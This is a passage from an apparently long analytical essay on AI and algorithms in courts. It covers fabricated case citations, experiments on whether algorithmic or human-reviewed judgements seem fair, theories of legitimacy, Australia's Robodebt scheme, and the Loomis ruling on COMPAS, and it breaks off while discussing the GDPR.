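The commissioner's mistake was ordinary carelessness. Nothing in the opinion suggests that she consulted an AI tool or knew that one might be involved. She relied on the lawyers, and had more reason than usual to do so because the losing side was presenting authorities against its own position. Torres's lawyer made the same kind of mistake with less excuse, because a quick search could have helped Torres.

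Bonar's reply on appeal comes closest to automation bias. By then her opponent had told her that Twigg was invented, and she had found the real Teegarden case, which did not match her citation. If an AI tool supplied the new details about Twigg and she believed them over that evidence, this was the strong form of the bias. But she could not remember where the details came from, and a lawyer who has been accused has other reasons to insist that she is right.

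She said she had not checked the citations earlier because they were already in the court's official record and she assumed they were sound. Her own side had helped put them there. Each person who repeated the false precedent made it look better established to the next, and by the time it reached the appeal court it had a commissioner's approval.

### Why the known failures are a poor sample

In all three episodes, a party to the case found the error, rather than the court's own checks. The defendants in the two federal cases had capable lawyers who studied the orders closely, and a reader could confirm every mistake they listed by looking something up. Such errors are the most likely to be found. If a draft left out a defendant's best argument, it would contain nothing false to look up, and his lawyer might blame the judge's reasoning without ever suspecting the software.

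Many litigants have no lawyer to read the order. In California debt collection cases, where few defendants respond, a false statement in a drafted judgment could stay on the record indefinitely because the plaintiff has no reason to point it out.

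## Experiments on whether the public finds AI-assisted judgement fair

A court's perceived legitimacy depends on whether litigants think it treated them fairly. They form this opinion even if, for lack of a lawyer, they never learn that software helped write the judgment against them. Researchers have tested how such opinions change when an algorithm advises or replaces the judge.

### What people expect of a fair procedure

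According to procedural justice theory, how an authority reaches a decision affects whether people accept it, even when they lose. Peluso Lopes (2025), in *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, traces the idea to laboratory studies by the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker. Participants thought outcomes were fairer when the parties had more control over presenting evidence and arguments, regardless of who won. Later field studies of real trials and hearings found that people who considered the procedure fair were more willing to obey the decision and more likely to see the authorities as legitimate.

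Tom Tyler identified four things people expect from a legal authority. They want to have a chance to tell their side (voice), to believe the authority is trying to be fair to them (trust), to be treated politely and have their rights respected as full members of society (standing), and to be treated the same as everyone else (neutrality).

Software could plausibly give the 21-year-old at the bail hearing some voice by recording his account of why he missed court. The Public Safety Assessment is consistent, which is one part of neutrality, though a consistent tool can still be biased. Trust and standing are harder for a machine to supply. A score has no intentions, so he cannot believe that it is trying to be fair, and a printout is hardly a sign that his community respects him.

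Peluso Lopes argues that AI can damage perceptions of fairness in ways that human judging does not. A commentary in The Nation (2026) goes further, arguing that robot judges only compute, so they cannot make people feel that someone has listened to their argument. Both claims are partly predictions about how people will react, which experiments can test.

### A hearing before an algorithm

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, gave 1,710 Americans one story each about a 25-year-old called John Smith. In every story the decision went against John, who was refused a refund on a $2,500 camera, denied bail on a drug charge, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The stories varied in whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether people could follow the reasoning, but always described the decision-maker as highly competent.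 Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

Ratings were 0.47 points lower on average when an algorithm decided, a difference the researchers call the human-AI fairness gap. The gap did not differ measurably between the three stories, although John stood to lose far more in the sentencing case than in the camera dispute.

The kind of case affected fairness ratings more than whether a human or an algorithm decided it. In the published estimates, people rated the fairness of an algorithm that denied bail at about 4.2 and that of a human arbitrator who refused a refund at about 3.6. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia suggest that people may consider private arbitration less fair than a public court, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

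A second experiment, with 5,086 people, used only the bail story and found a gap of 0.58 points. The average ratings below are calculated from its published estimates.

| Procedure | Human decides | Algorithm decides | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 | 0.52 |
| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 | 0.65 |
| Reasoning hard to understand | 4.60 | 4.06 | 0.54 |
| Reasoning easy to understand | 4.94 | 4.32 | 0.62 |

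Across human and algorithmic decision-makers, a hearing raised the fairness rating by 0.29 points and understandable reasoning raised it by 0.30. Together, these increases roughly equal the gap between the ratings of humans and algorithms, so an algorithm that offered both was rated about as fair as a human who offered neither. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia call this "algorithmic offsetting".

This comparison favours the algorithm, because a human judge can also hold a hearing and explain her decision. When both offered the same procedure, the gap in perceived fairness remained, and it was slightly wider with a hearing than without one, though that difference could be chance. The man at the bail hearing already gets to speak to a judge, so replacing her with an algorithm that offers a hearing would probably still seem less fair. Using a hearing to offset the gap is more relevant to cases that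 courts decide on paper, such as California's default judgments, where any hearing would be an addition.

The results are evidence against the view that people would find a hearing before a machine meaningless. However, participants read in the story that the hearing enabled the algorithm to evaluate John's credibility and emotions, and a real defendant might not believe that it could.

Participants also rated how accurate and thorough the decision-maker was, whether it understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel he had a voice. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27%, compared with 12% for understanding and 2% for voice. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia infer that the gap could shrink or reverse if algorithms prove more accurate than judges. But participants rated fairness before they answered these questions, so some may have rated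 the algorithm inaccurate because they had just rated it unfair.

Other research has had mixed results. Yalcin and colleagues' *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* (2022) also found that people trust human judges more than algorithmic ones. But *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a systematic review, includes studies that found no difference and one in which people considered algorithms fairer than humans for high-impact decisions in health and justice. Another study it covers found that German and American participants rated algorithms as more consistent and humans as more personable. Whether algorithms or humans seem fairer may therefore depend partly on which aspect of fairness researchers ask about.

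### A judge who consults an algorithm

Most courts that use algorithms have a human make the decision. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on this arrangement with 7,651 participants. They evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation before making the final decision.

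In a seminar talk on the same research, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, Hermstrüwer (2026) said that the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one kind of court. In the human and mixed courts, they also varied whether the judge reviewed the case thoroughly or briefly.

People again considered the algorithm less fair than the human. Adding a human reviewer removed the gap, even when the review was minimal.

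Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, found the same pattern among 264 participants who evaluated a legal decision. Participants rated decisions attributed to an AI judge as less fair, both in procedure and in how the judge treated people, but rated mixed decisions much like human ones. The study adds only modest support, because it could have missed a difference between mixed and human decisions as large as the gaps in the two robot-court experiments, which were about 0.24 and 0.33 standard deviations. If the three groups were equal, each had 88 people, and the margin of error for a difference between two groups would be about 0.3 standard deviations.

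Studies disagree about whether people find mixed procedures fairer than human judgement alone. *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) cites American research in which people trusted judges most when the judges relied only on their own expertise, and less when AI assisted them. The 2021 review describes a study in which human oversight made algorithmic decisions seem fairer, but still less fair than purely human ones. But Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, in *Fair governance with humans and machines*, found that people gave the highest fairness scores to machine predictions with high human involvement. Their scenarios concerned policing, school admissions and the placement of refugees, where people may have different expectations than they do of a court.

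Part of the disagreement may come from what participants could compare. People who read about a single judge using an algorithm may concentrate on the judge, while people asked to compare that judge with one who works alone will notice the algorithm. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), a set of British studies of how people react to different explanations of algorithmic decisions, allowed for this possibility by including one online study in which each person saw one style of explanation and another in which each saw several.

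Opinion polls measure views on a policy in general, and their questions also draw attention to the algorithm. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey cited in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), 56% of Americans said using criminal risk assessment for people up for parole was unacceptable, and 42% said it was acceptable. A court might therefore find that people accept individual AI-assisted decisions but oppose the policy of using AI.

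### Why the human reviewer reassured some people less

In the 2026 experiments, the human reviewer removed the gap among white and conservative participants, but only partly among black liberals. In an earlier talk on the research, Langenbach (2025) reported that the gap was smaller among black participants than white ones. Hermstrüwer added that black participants rated the mixed courts less fair than white participants did.

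These findings are compatible, as an example with invented ratings shows.

| Participants | Human | Algorithm | Human with algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 5.0 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Black liberal | 4.7 | 4.4 | 4.5 |

Here the gap that black liberal participants see between the human and the algorithm is only half as large, but adding a human reviewer closes just a third of it.

One possible reason is that a human reviewer reassures people only to the extent that they trust human judges. Someone who expects judges to be biased has less reason to object when an algorithm replaces the judge, or to be reassured when a judge supervises the algorithm. A 2024 American study by Kim and Peng, also cited in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, fits this explanation, since racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judging more than the majority did. Black participants would also have grounds for doubting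 the reviewer, because judges in Kentucky set aside lenient recommendations more often for black defendants than for similar white ones. But this doesn't explain why political views also mattered, and the explanation needs a direct test.

An average for the whole public can hide this difference. The people least reassured by a human reviewer may include many of those with the most reason to care about how courts use risk scores.

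### Human-washing

Chen and colleagues warn that their findings point to a risk of "human-washing", in which nominal human oversight leads people to accept a flawed algorithmic process. The example below illustrates how this could happen, using invented error rates and ratings that follow the pattern found in their study.

| Procedure | Wrong decisions out of 100 | Perceived fairness |
|---|---|---|
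| Algorithm alone | 20 | Lower than a human judge |
| Algorithm with a brief human review | 18 | Same as a human judge |
| Algorithm with a thorough human review | 8 | Same as a human judge |

The brief review prevents only two errors but gains as much public acceptance as the thorough one. A court that cared mainly about acceptance would have no reason to pay for the thorough review.

Green argued that a human signature makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable, and these experiments support part of that claim. They compared procedures rather than good and bad algorithms, so they don't show that people would keep accepting a system after learning it was faulty. They do suggest that telling the public how little the judge reviews would be a weak safeguard, because the stories already told participants whether the review was brief or thorough, and this hardly affected their ratings.

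The result is also hard to reconcile with the earlier finding about thoroughness. If people distrust algorithms partly because they seem less thorough, a thorough human review should reassure them more than a brief one. Perhaps participants assumed that even a brief look would catch serious mistakes. The experiments on automation bias give little support to that assumption, since many people in them failed to correct wrong advice even with all the contrary evidence in front of them.

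Participants may instead have valued having a person responsible for the decision. A defendant can address a judge, and a higher court can ask her for reasons, however long she spent on the case. On this view, participants weren't fooled, because they were rating her accountability rather than how closely she examined the case. This would be a good defence of the mixed procedure if the judge were able and willing to reject a bad recommendation. If she signs whatever the system produces, the defendant can still complain to her, but nobody has considered his case.

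A court cannot conclude from public acceptance that its human oversight works, or that it is entitled to decide cases with AI assistance. It would learn more about its oversight from a test with planted errors than from public acceptance or agreement rates.

### Whether reasons or winning make people accept a decision

In the robot-court experiments, some participants read a story in which the algorithm's reasoning followed a flowchart that John or anyone else could use to work out how much each factor mattered. This assurance alone raised the fairness rating by 0.3 points. Participants did not see an explanation, so the experiments do not show that explaining an algorithm makes it seem fairer, as is sometimes claimed.

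A court could give that assurance without a useful explanation behind it. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia acknowledge this danger. They mention untrue "faux explanations" that calm people, and long hearings that never change the result.

Henning and Langenbach (2026) report in *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap* that giving people reasons makes public decisions seem fairer. This fits older research on human decision-makers, reviewed by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, which found that people who lose ask for reasons more often than those who win, and accept an explanation more readily if it is specific and seems sincere. A man denied bail is likely to accept "you missed a hearing last year and have a charge pending" more readily than a statement that the court used a validated instrument. The specific explanation also gives him two facts he can dispute.

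*Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) summarises research which found that a legitimate way to contest a decision makes the procedure seem fairer and can influence whether people accept the outcome. How the appeal process works also matters. In a study by Myers West, social media users who had appealed against moderation decisions complained of unclear instructions, no reply and no access to a human. A bail court that offered only a form on a website could expect similar complaints.

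Giving reasons and allowing appeals can improve the decision as well as its reputation, which a reassuring sentence about the algorithm cannot do. For example, they can expose an out-of-date entry in the defendant's record. But a court that measures only satisfaction cannot tell whether its explanations help people find errors or make them less likely to check.

Peluso Lopes reports that people are more satisfied when they win. In the research she reviews, however, losers who consider the procedure fair do not usually turn against the judge or the legal system. People's views of legal authorities depend more on whether the procedure seemed fair than on who won.

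That research mostly concerned human authorities, and the robot-court experiments cannot show whether its findings apply to algorithms because John lost in every story. To test this, researchers would have to vary the outcome as well as the procedure, and preferably have the decision affect the participants themselves. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) used such a design outside the courtroom. Online workers were told that an algorithm had checked their work history and had either passed or failed them for a special qualification. Some were also shown error rates that differed between demographic groups. A court version could test whether people mind a biased tool less when it recommends their release.

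### Onlookers and defendants

Nearly all the participants in the court experiments were onlookers. They read a short story, gave their ratings and lost nothing if the judge was wrong. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, for example, asked their participants whether John, a character in the story, would feel that he had a good opportunity to speak. A real defendant knows whether he had that opportunity, and he also sees things that a story leaves out, such as whether the judge looked at him or read from a screen.

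It is hard to predict whether defendants would be more critical than onlookers, and the onlookers' average rating would not show how a particular defendant would react. One who thinks the judge has prejudged him might welcome a score that favours release, while another might see the same score as proof that nobody considered his circumstances.

Ratings of fairness are also only a step towards perceived legitimacy, which includes the belief that people ought to obey. The evidence that fair treatment leads to obedience comes mostly from people's dealings with human authorities. An online participant's fairness rating of 5 out of 7 for an AI-assisted bail decision does not show that he would come to court because he thought the decision fair. Most of the court experiments described here took place in the United States, and Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia caution that people elsewhere may expect different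 things of a judge.

A field trial could address several of these problems. The court in Dane County already decided at random which cases came with a printout. In a similar trial, researchers could tell defendants whether the judge had seen a score, ask them afterwards whether the hearing was fair, and record whether they came back to court. They would have to interview jailed defendants as well as released ones, because a survey of only the released would mostly measure the opinions of people who got a favourable decision.

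## Whether legitimacy can be a property of a system

Even if every defendant in such a trial thought their hearing was fair, the court might have had no right to detain any of them. That right is normative legitimacy, and only argument can settle whether design can produce it. Flórez Rojas (2025), in *Algocracy in the Judiciary*, similarly distinguishes legitimacy, which justifies authority, from trust, which is how people respond to an institution's behaviour. She also thinks legal legitimacy depends partly on public acceptance, so on her view a court that everyone distrusts has lost some of its legitimacy.

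### The case against designed-in legitimacy

The argument against has two premises and a conclusion.

1. A court's judgement is legitimate only if someone with authority makes it, the stated reasons are the ones that moved the decision, and someone answers for it.
2. Software alone can supply none of these.
3. Legitimacy therefore belongs to the institution that uses the software, and no designer can build it into the software itself.

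The philosophers Seth Lazar and John Danaher provide much of the support for this argument. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) asks what those who hold power over others use it for, how they use it, and who gave them the right. Good results answer only the first question. People have reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator, because he rules them without their authorisation.

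Lazar adds a publicity requirement, which is that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to find out whether those who govern them do so legitimately and with proper authority. He imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables. A computer picks them at random, in secret, and nobody keeps a record. The next day none of them can prove they are constables, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give them any authority.

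*The Threat of Algocracy* (Danaher, 2016) argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by reducing the scope for both. Danaher illustrates the risk with an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item on whichever shelf has room. The workers know that the purpose is to save space, but they can't find anything without the software. Danaher thinks that when the state uses a system to coerce people, they must be able to examine and criticise the factors it relies on, not just know its general purpose.

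Danaher's argument applies best to systems that nobody can understand. It has less force against the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), because a defendant can calculate the score by hand but can't reconstruct a judge's reasoning in the same way.

### The case for it

Designers can meet some of the conditions of legitimacy. They can make a tool treat like cases alike, publish its criteria, record the basis for each decision, and give people a way to challenge it. Lazar's account of legitimate procedure includes clear public rules, consistent application, due process and accountability. He thinks that courts and agencies can meet the publicity requirement without explaining the inner workings of a complex model. He also thinks that legitimacy comes in degrees, so on his account a court that publishes its point table is more legitimate than one that hides it, other things being equal.

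Human judges are also an imperfect standard of comparison. Danaher discusses Tal Zarsky's argument that automation can protect minorities by limiting officials' discretion and the unconscious bias that comes with it. Zarsky suggests that privileged people may dislike automation because they can count on human officials to favour them. Danaher does not endorse this, since programmers can build their own biases into a system, but he sees the possible gain in fairness as one reason not to simply resist algorithms. The field evidence is mixed, since discretion widened a racial gap in Kentucky's bail decisions but narrowed one in Pennsylvania's child-welfare screening.

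The conditions that designers can secure are not enough to make a system legitimate. A tool can apply an unlawful rule with perfect consistency, and a complete record may show only that nobody had the authority to adopt the rule.

### Where a judge gets her authority

Like software, a judge cannot authorise herself. She may decide bail because the law created her office and someone appointed her to it. If a legislature openly passed a law releasing everyone below a certain score, those releases would also get their authority from the law. The town's mistake in Lazar's story was secrecy, and the town would have made the same mistake if a clerk had drawn the names from a hat. This part of the case against designed-in legitimacy therefore shows that legitimacy comes from institutions, but it applies to people as much as to software.

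Software can move authority to people who were never given it. Lazar points out that people could once influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions only through legislation or the courts. Now the head of the company that makes COMPAS can do so by telling engineers to prefer one definition of fairness to another. Choosing the threshold for "high risk" can have the same effect. Lazar wants an audit trail that leads from each decision to the person who made it, then to whoever authorised that person, and finally to the public. Designers can build this trail, but they cannot supply the public authorisation it is meant to lead to.

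Accountability separates judges from software more clearly. A higher court can ask a judge for her reasons and reverse her decision, and in serious cases she can lose her office. A court can switch off a faulty program, but that doesn't hold anyone responsible for using it.

### Whether written reasons report what moved the judge

Ebbesen and Konecni's bail research suggested that the reasons judges state may not be their real ones. If legitimacy required an accurate report of the judge's thinking, many ordinary judgments would not be legitimate.

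In reply to a similar objection, Lazar argues that an institution can explain its decisions without access to anyone's private motives. It can state what procedure it followed, what evidence it used, what rationale it offered, whether it treated like cases alike, and who decided. This reply defends human judges but also makes the requirement easier for software to meet, and Lazar accepts that algorithmic decisions could in principle satisfy it.

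A practical test of whether a reason mattered is whether the decision changes when the reason turns out to be false. Suppose a judge refuses bail because of a pending charge, and the defence shows that prosecutors have dropped it. The charge mattered if she reconsiders, even if other things also influenced her, but it probably didn't if she immediately finds another reason for the same result. The PSA score passes this test automatically, since correcting the entry lowers the score. An assistant that drafts orders might fail it by reaching the same conclusion from the corrected file and giving new reasons.

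Some people would accept decisions made for reasons nobody understands if the results were better, as patients do when they choose a treatment that works over one that doctors can explain. Lazar answers that medicine has clinical trials, well-founded trust in doctors, and interests that doctor and patient share. He says that randomised trials could not conceivably be used to check predictions about defendants awaiting trial. That is too strong, because the court in Dane County randomised whether the judge saw the score. But even that trial could not show what a particular detainee would have done if released. Lazar's point about shared interests is harder to answer, since a defendant and the state often want different things.

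Lazar also thinks understanding has value apart from accuracy. Someone who follows a horoscope and happens to do well is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices for reasons they understand. He says a community is likewise less self-determining when its officials rely on models that nobody can understand.

### What a signature adds

A judge who signs a draft takes responsibility for it, even when a lawyer wrote it, as in *Campos v. Munoz*. But a signature does not show that the judge did the reasoning, or even followed it. If the two American federal judges signed their withdrawn orders without reading them closely, they were responsible for arguments they had never considered.

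It is reasonable to require that a judge understand the argument in a draft, be free to reject it, and be able to defend it when asked about a point the draft does not cover. Otherwise, her signature may amount to human-washing. Requiring her to write every sentence herself would be too strict, because law clerks have long drafted for judges.

Danaher gives two reasons to doubt that human review can restore legitimacy. Some systems are too complex for any reviewer to follow. Others make sense only to specialists, so judges and citizens have to rely on the specialists' judgement, and rule by algorithm becomes rule by experts. He also cites evidence from chess that strong players can be poor partners for a computer because they second-guess it too often. If the best results come from deferring to the machine, the human partner contributes little understanding.

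The first of these reasons is weaker for drafted text than for predictions. A judge can test a draft's argument by checking that a cited precedent exists and supports the point. She doesn't need to know how the model produced the text, just as she can check a clerk's draft without knowing how the clerk arrived at it. These checks don't reveal what the draft left out. A prediction contains no legal argument to test, so the judge has to rely on statistics about the tool's accuracy, and Danaher's worry about experts applies. Courts already depend on expert witnesses, but the parties can usually question them. A judge who receives only a printed score has nobody to question unless the court arranges for someone to answer questions about it.

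### One bail refusal, explained and justified

Explaining an output means saying how it came about. Justifying a decision means showing that the decision-maker was entitled to make it. Suppose a judge refuses bail to the 21-year-old man, under an invented law that allows detention only when no condition of release would give enough assurance that he will return to court. An explanation of his score might read:

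> The defendant scored 4 out of 6 for failure to appear. He received two points for a missed hearing in the past two years, one for a pending charge and one for a misdemeanour conviction.

A justification of the refusal might read:

> The defendant missed a hearing last year. His lawyer says he was in hospital, but the hospital's records show he had left two days earlier. He has since ignored three letters from the court and has given no address where staff could contact him. The court considered reminders and supervision, but neither would work if staff could not reach him.

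Even if the explanation is accurate in every detail, the refusal could still be unlawful, because the explanation doesn't mention the legal test or any alternative to jail. In New Mexico, most people with that score came to court. The justification connects facts about the man to what the law requires, and his lawyer can dispute each step, for example by providing an address.

A justification can also hide what happened. The judge may have refused bail because of the score and found the other reasons afterwards. Lazar calls an account that shows only why a decision was permissible a "mere justification", and argues that the public is also owed an account of how and why the decision was made. He notes that people may need explanations most when the decision was unjustified, since an explanation can expose the fault. The explanation he has in mind covers much more than a list of points, including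 the rules applied, the data behind them, whether a small change in the input would have reversed the result, and which people were responsible.

### What a defendant needs in order to contest a decision

Contestability is an affected person's practical ability to challenge a decision and its basis. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of value in it. It helps courts find errors, and it is a way of respecting the people involved in a case, even if the result stays the same.

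| What he needs to know | By when | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| That the court used a tool, and for what | Before the hearing | The court |
| What information about him the tool used | Early enough to correct it | The office that prepared the report |
| How the tool turns that information into advice | Before the court uses the tool at all | The court and the supplier |
| How often the advice is wrong in that court | Before the hearing | An independent auditor |
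| Why the judge followed the advice | With the decision, in time to appeal | The judge |

The deadlines may be the hardest to meet. A full explanation that arrives after 30 days is of little use to a man who has spent those days in jail. It also matters who gives the explanation, because a supplier can explain its software but not why the judge followed the advice.

Some tools in use elsewhere can supply only part of this. Metikoš and van Domselaar describe ADELE, a pilot system that predicts case outcomes for Italian and Bulgarian judges. It comes with a general account of how it works but cannot explain a particular prediction. INACIA, a Brazilian system built on a language model, sorts cases by whether they have a basis in law and gives reasons for each classification. Specific reasons give a person more to dispute, but they help only if they accurately reflect how the system reached its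 result.

Whether an approximate explanation is enough depends on its purpose. Suppose a method correctly names the factor that most affected the score in 90 cases out of 100. In the other ten, the defence may waste time disputing a factor that made little difference. For finding errors, this is still better than no explanation, because 90 defendants get a useful lead. If the purpose is to respect each defendant, the method is harder to accept, because the court has told ten people something false about why a tool classed them as dangerous. An auditor looking for patterns across thousands of cases could tolerate such errors more easily than a defendant, who has only one hearing.

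A court can avoid the problem by using a tool simple enough to explain exactly, as the PSA is. This may cost some accuracy.

Lazar thinks explanations are owed mainly to the political community and only partly to the person affected. He says that when a decision is substantively right, that person often has no valid complaint about an illegitimate procedure, but the public still does. This is a good reason to publish thresholds and error rates, but it doesn't justify giving the individual less explanation, because a court often finds out whether its decision was right only when that person can challenge it.

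Lazar also allows some secrecy where people could exploit knowledge of a system, as long as elected representatives can inspect it. That exception hardly applies to bail, because a defendant can improve his failure-to-appear score by coming to court, which is what the court wants.

### How Robodebt worked

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a useful test of whether good design can make up for a missing legal basis. It aimed to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. The scheme began with pilots in 2015, moved online in 2016 and ran in various forms for about four years. The government wanted as little human involvement as possible, so it wasn't strictly a decision-support system.

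According to the overview of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), reprinted in the Tasmanian Times (2023), officials before Robodebt used mismatches between tax and welfare records to select about 20,000 files a year for manual review. Under Robodebt, the government planned to process 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. If a person did not explain a mismatch, the software divided the income reported by their employer equally among the fortnights in the period and calculated a debt from the result. But the law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight.

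In an example with invented figures, a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she claims benefit. Her benefit is $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $150. She reports her income correctly and receives the full $600 in each of the 13 fortnights without work.

| | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | $0 | $500 |
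| Correct benefit, according to that income | $600 | $425 |
| Supposed overpayment over 13 fortnights | $0 | $2,275 |
| With a 10% penalty | $0 | $2,502.50 |

The software did not need machine learning to do this. Averaging meant dividing by 26, which is easy to understand, so checking for systems beyond human comprehension, which were Danaher's concern, would not have revealed the problem. Officials knew about the problem from the start. In 2014, government lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was needed.

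Lazar uses Robodebt as an example of how an explanation can expose a rule that the government had no right to apply. He writes that the rule had been found unconstitutional in the 1990s, but the Royal Commission describes it as conflicting with the Social Security Act 1991. The difference matters because Parliament can remove a conflict with an ordinary law by amending that law.

### Whether a clearer interface could have cured it

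The scheme was badly designed, even apart from its legal problems. Nobody had tested the online screens with users before the launch. Officials left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online. Recipients had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. People who confirmed their yearly income got no warning that the software would average it.

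Better design could have prevented much of the harm. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. Suppose 1,000 people are in the same position as the woman in the example, and everyone who responds can prove their real earnings. If 400 respond, the software assigns false debts to the other 600. If clearer letters and screens persuade 800 to respond, it assigns false debts to only 200. That would be a large improvement, but those 200 debts would have no better legal basis than the 600. The department would still be making people disprove debts for which it lacked adequate evidence.

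A completely honest interface would have told people that the software assumed they had earned the same amount every fortnight, although the law required it to use their actual earnings. An interface could omit this information and still be easy to use. Disclosing it could have helped people challenge the scheme, but only by showing them that the scheme was unlawful.

The government tried to improve the scheme without changing its basis. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the government paused the online system in January 2017 to fix problems with people's experience of it. In April the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, found the system consistent with the law, and it resumed. It continued until shortly after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging were unlawful. The government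 later cancelled the debts based on averaging and repaid the money it had collected.

Outside review had failed partly because officials withheld the truth. The anti-corruption commission found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and another had misled colleagues preparing the proposal for Cabinet. It cleared the other four people it investigated and referred nobody to prosecutors, because key admissions could not be used in a criminal court. These findings came 11 years after the scheme began, so having people in charge did not ensure that anyone answered for it promptly.

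Cabinet's approval did not give the scheme proper authority either. Lazar compares authorisation to consent, and consent is doubtful when a person doesn't know what they are consenting to. The proposal put to ministers had concealed the use of averaging. Parliament could have changed the law, but the Royal Commission thought Parliament and the public would certainly have opposed this, since it would have rewritten people's entitlements for past years. The Commission also called averaging essentially unfair, because the scheme treated people as having had income when they had none. A new law would have made the debts lawful without removing that objection.

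The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme addressed design in its 57 recommendations, telling the welfare agency to use plain language and design its processes around the people it serves. It also recommended that every new budget proposal state whether it needs a change in the law and attach any legal advice on that point. For automated decisions, it called for a clear route to review, rules and algorithms that independent experts can examine, and a body with power to audit the systems. UTS (2023) reports that the government accepted the proposals for a legal framework and an audit body.

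A court could apply the same safeguards to a bail tool. Before anyone designs a screen, a lawyer from outside the project could state in writing which law permits the tool's rule, and the court could publish that opinion alongside the point table. A defendant could then challenge the rule itself as well as his score.

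## Court rulings and rules on human control

To keep a person in charge of decisions that software informs, courts and lawmakers have required written warnings, independent reasons, awareness of automation bias, and checks on everything the software produces. Each requirement rests on an assumption about how judges behave, and the experiments and field trials give some basis for testing it.

### Warnings and independent reasons in Loomis

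Wisconsin prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. The report for his sentencing rated him high-risk on all three COMPAS scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the risk tools, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history. The sentences totalled six years in prison and five under supervision.

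Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process because he could not test its accuracy while the company kept its method secret, because it relied on data about groups, and because it took his gender into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It noted that he could check the 21 questions and answers listed in the report, though not how the program used them. It thought that considering the score with other factors helps a judge reach an individual sentence, and that including gender makes the score more accurate.

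The court did limit how judges may use COMPAS. A judge may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether he can live safely in the community under supervision. She must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any sentencing report that includes a COMPAS score has to list these limits and warn the judge that:

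- the company does not disclose how it weighs the factors;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies question whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high-risk;
- nobody had yet validated it on people in Wisconsin;
- its developers designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The limits are hard to reconcile with another part of the ruling, which lets judges use COMPAS to divert low-risk offenders from prison. If 100 offenders are due to go to prison and a judge diverts the 30 with the lowest scores, the scores have also helped decide that the other 70 go to prison. The judge could reply that those 70 were going there anyway only if she had chosen prison before seeing any scores.

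The warnings advise judges to be careful but don't specify how much to adjust the scores. A judge who reads that some studies suggest the tool rates minority offenders too high still doesn't know whether to treat a 9 as an 8 or a 5. In Green and Chen's experiment, people's opinions of the score's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been, so a warning that lowers a judge's opinion of a tool may not help her see which scores are wrong.

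The duty to give independent reasons is more promising, because an appeal court can read them. In her concurrence in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that a judge who considers a risk-assessment tool must set out a meaningful process of reasoning on the record. But the duty is a weaker safeguard once the judge has seen the risk score.

Loomis's judge later said that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court concluded that the judge had given the score little or no weight. The judge may have been right, but he could not observe what he would have decided without it. In Agudo's first experiment, people who had just seen wrong advice did much worse than those who had not, though both groups believed they were giving their own judgement.

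Loomis's lawyer also conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. A judge who wants to avoid an appeal therefore has a reason to leave the score out of her explanation, even if it influenced her.

### When a score counts as the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a similar problem in lending. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely a person is to meet their payment commitments, and banks use that figure when deciding on loans. Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. If SCHUFA's calculation does not count as a decision, and a bank employee signs the bank's decision, the right seems not to apply.

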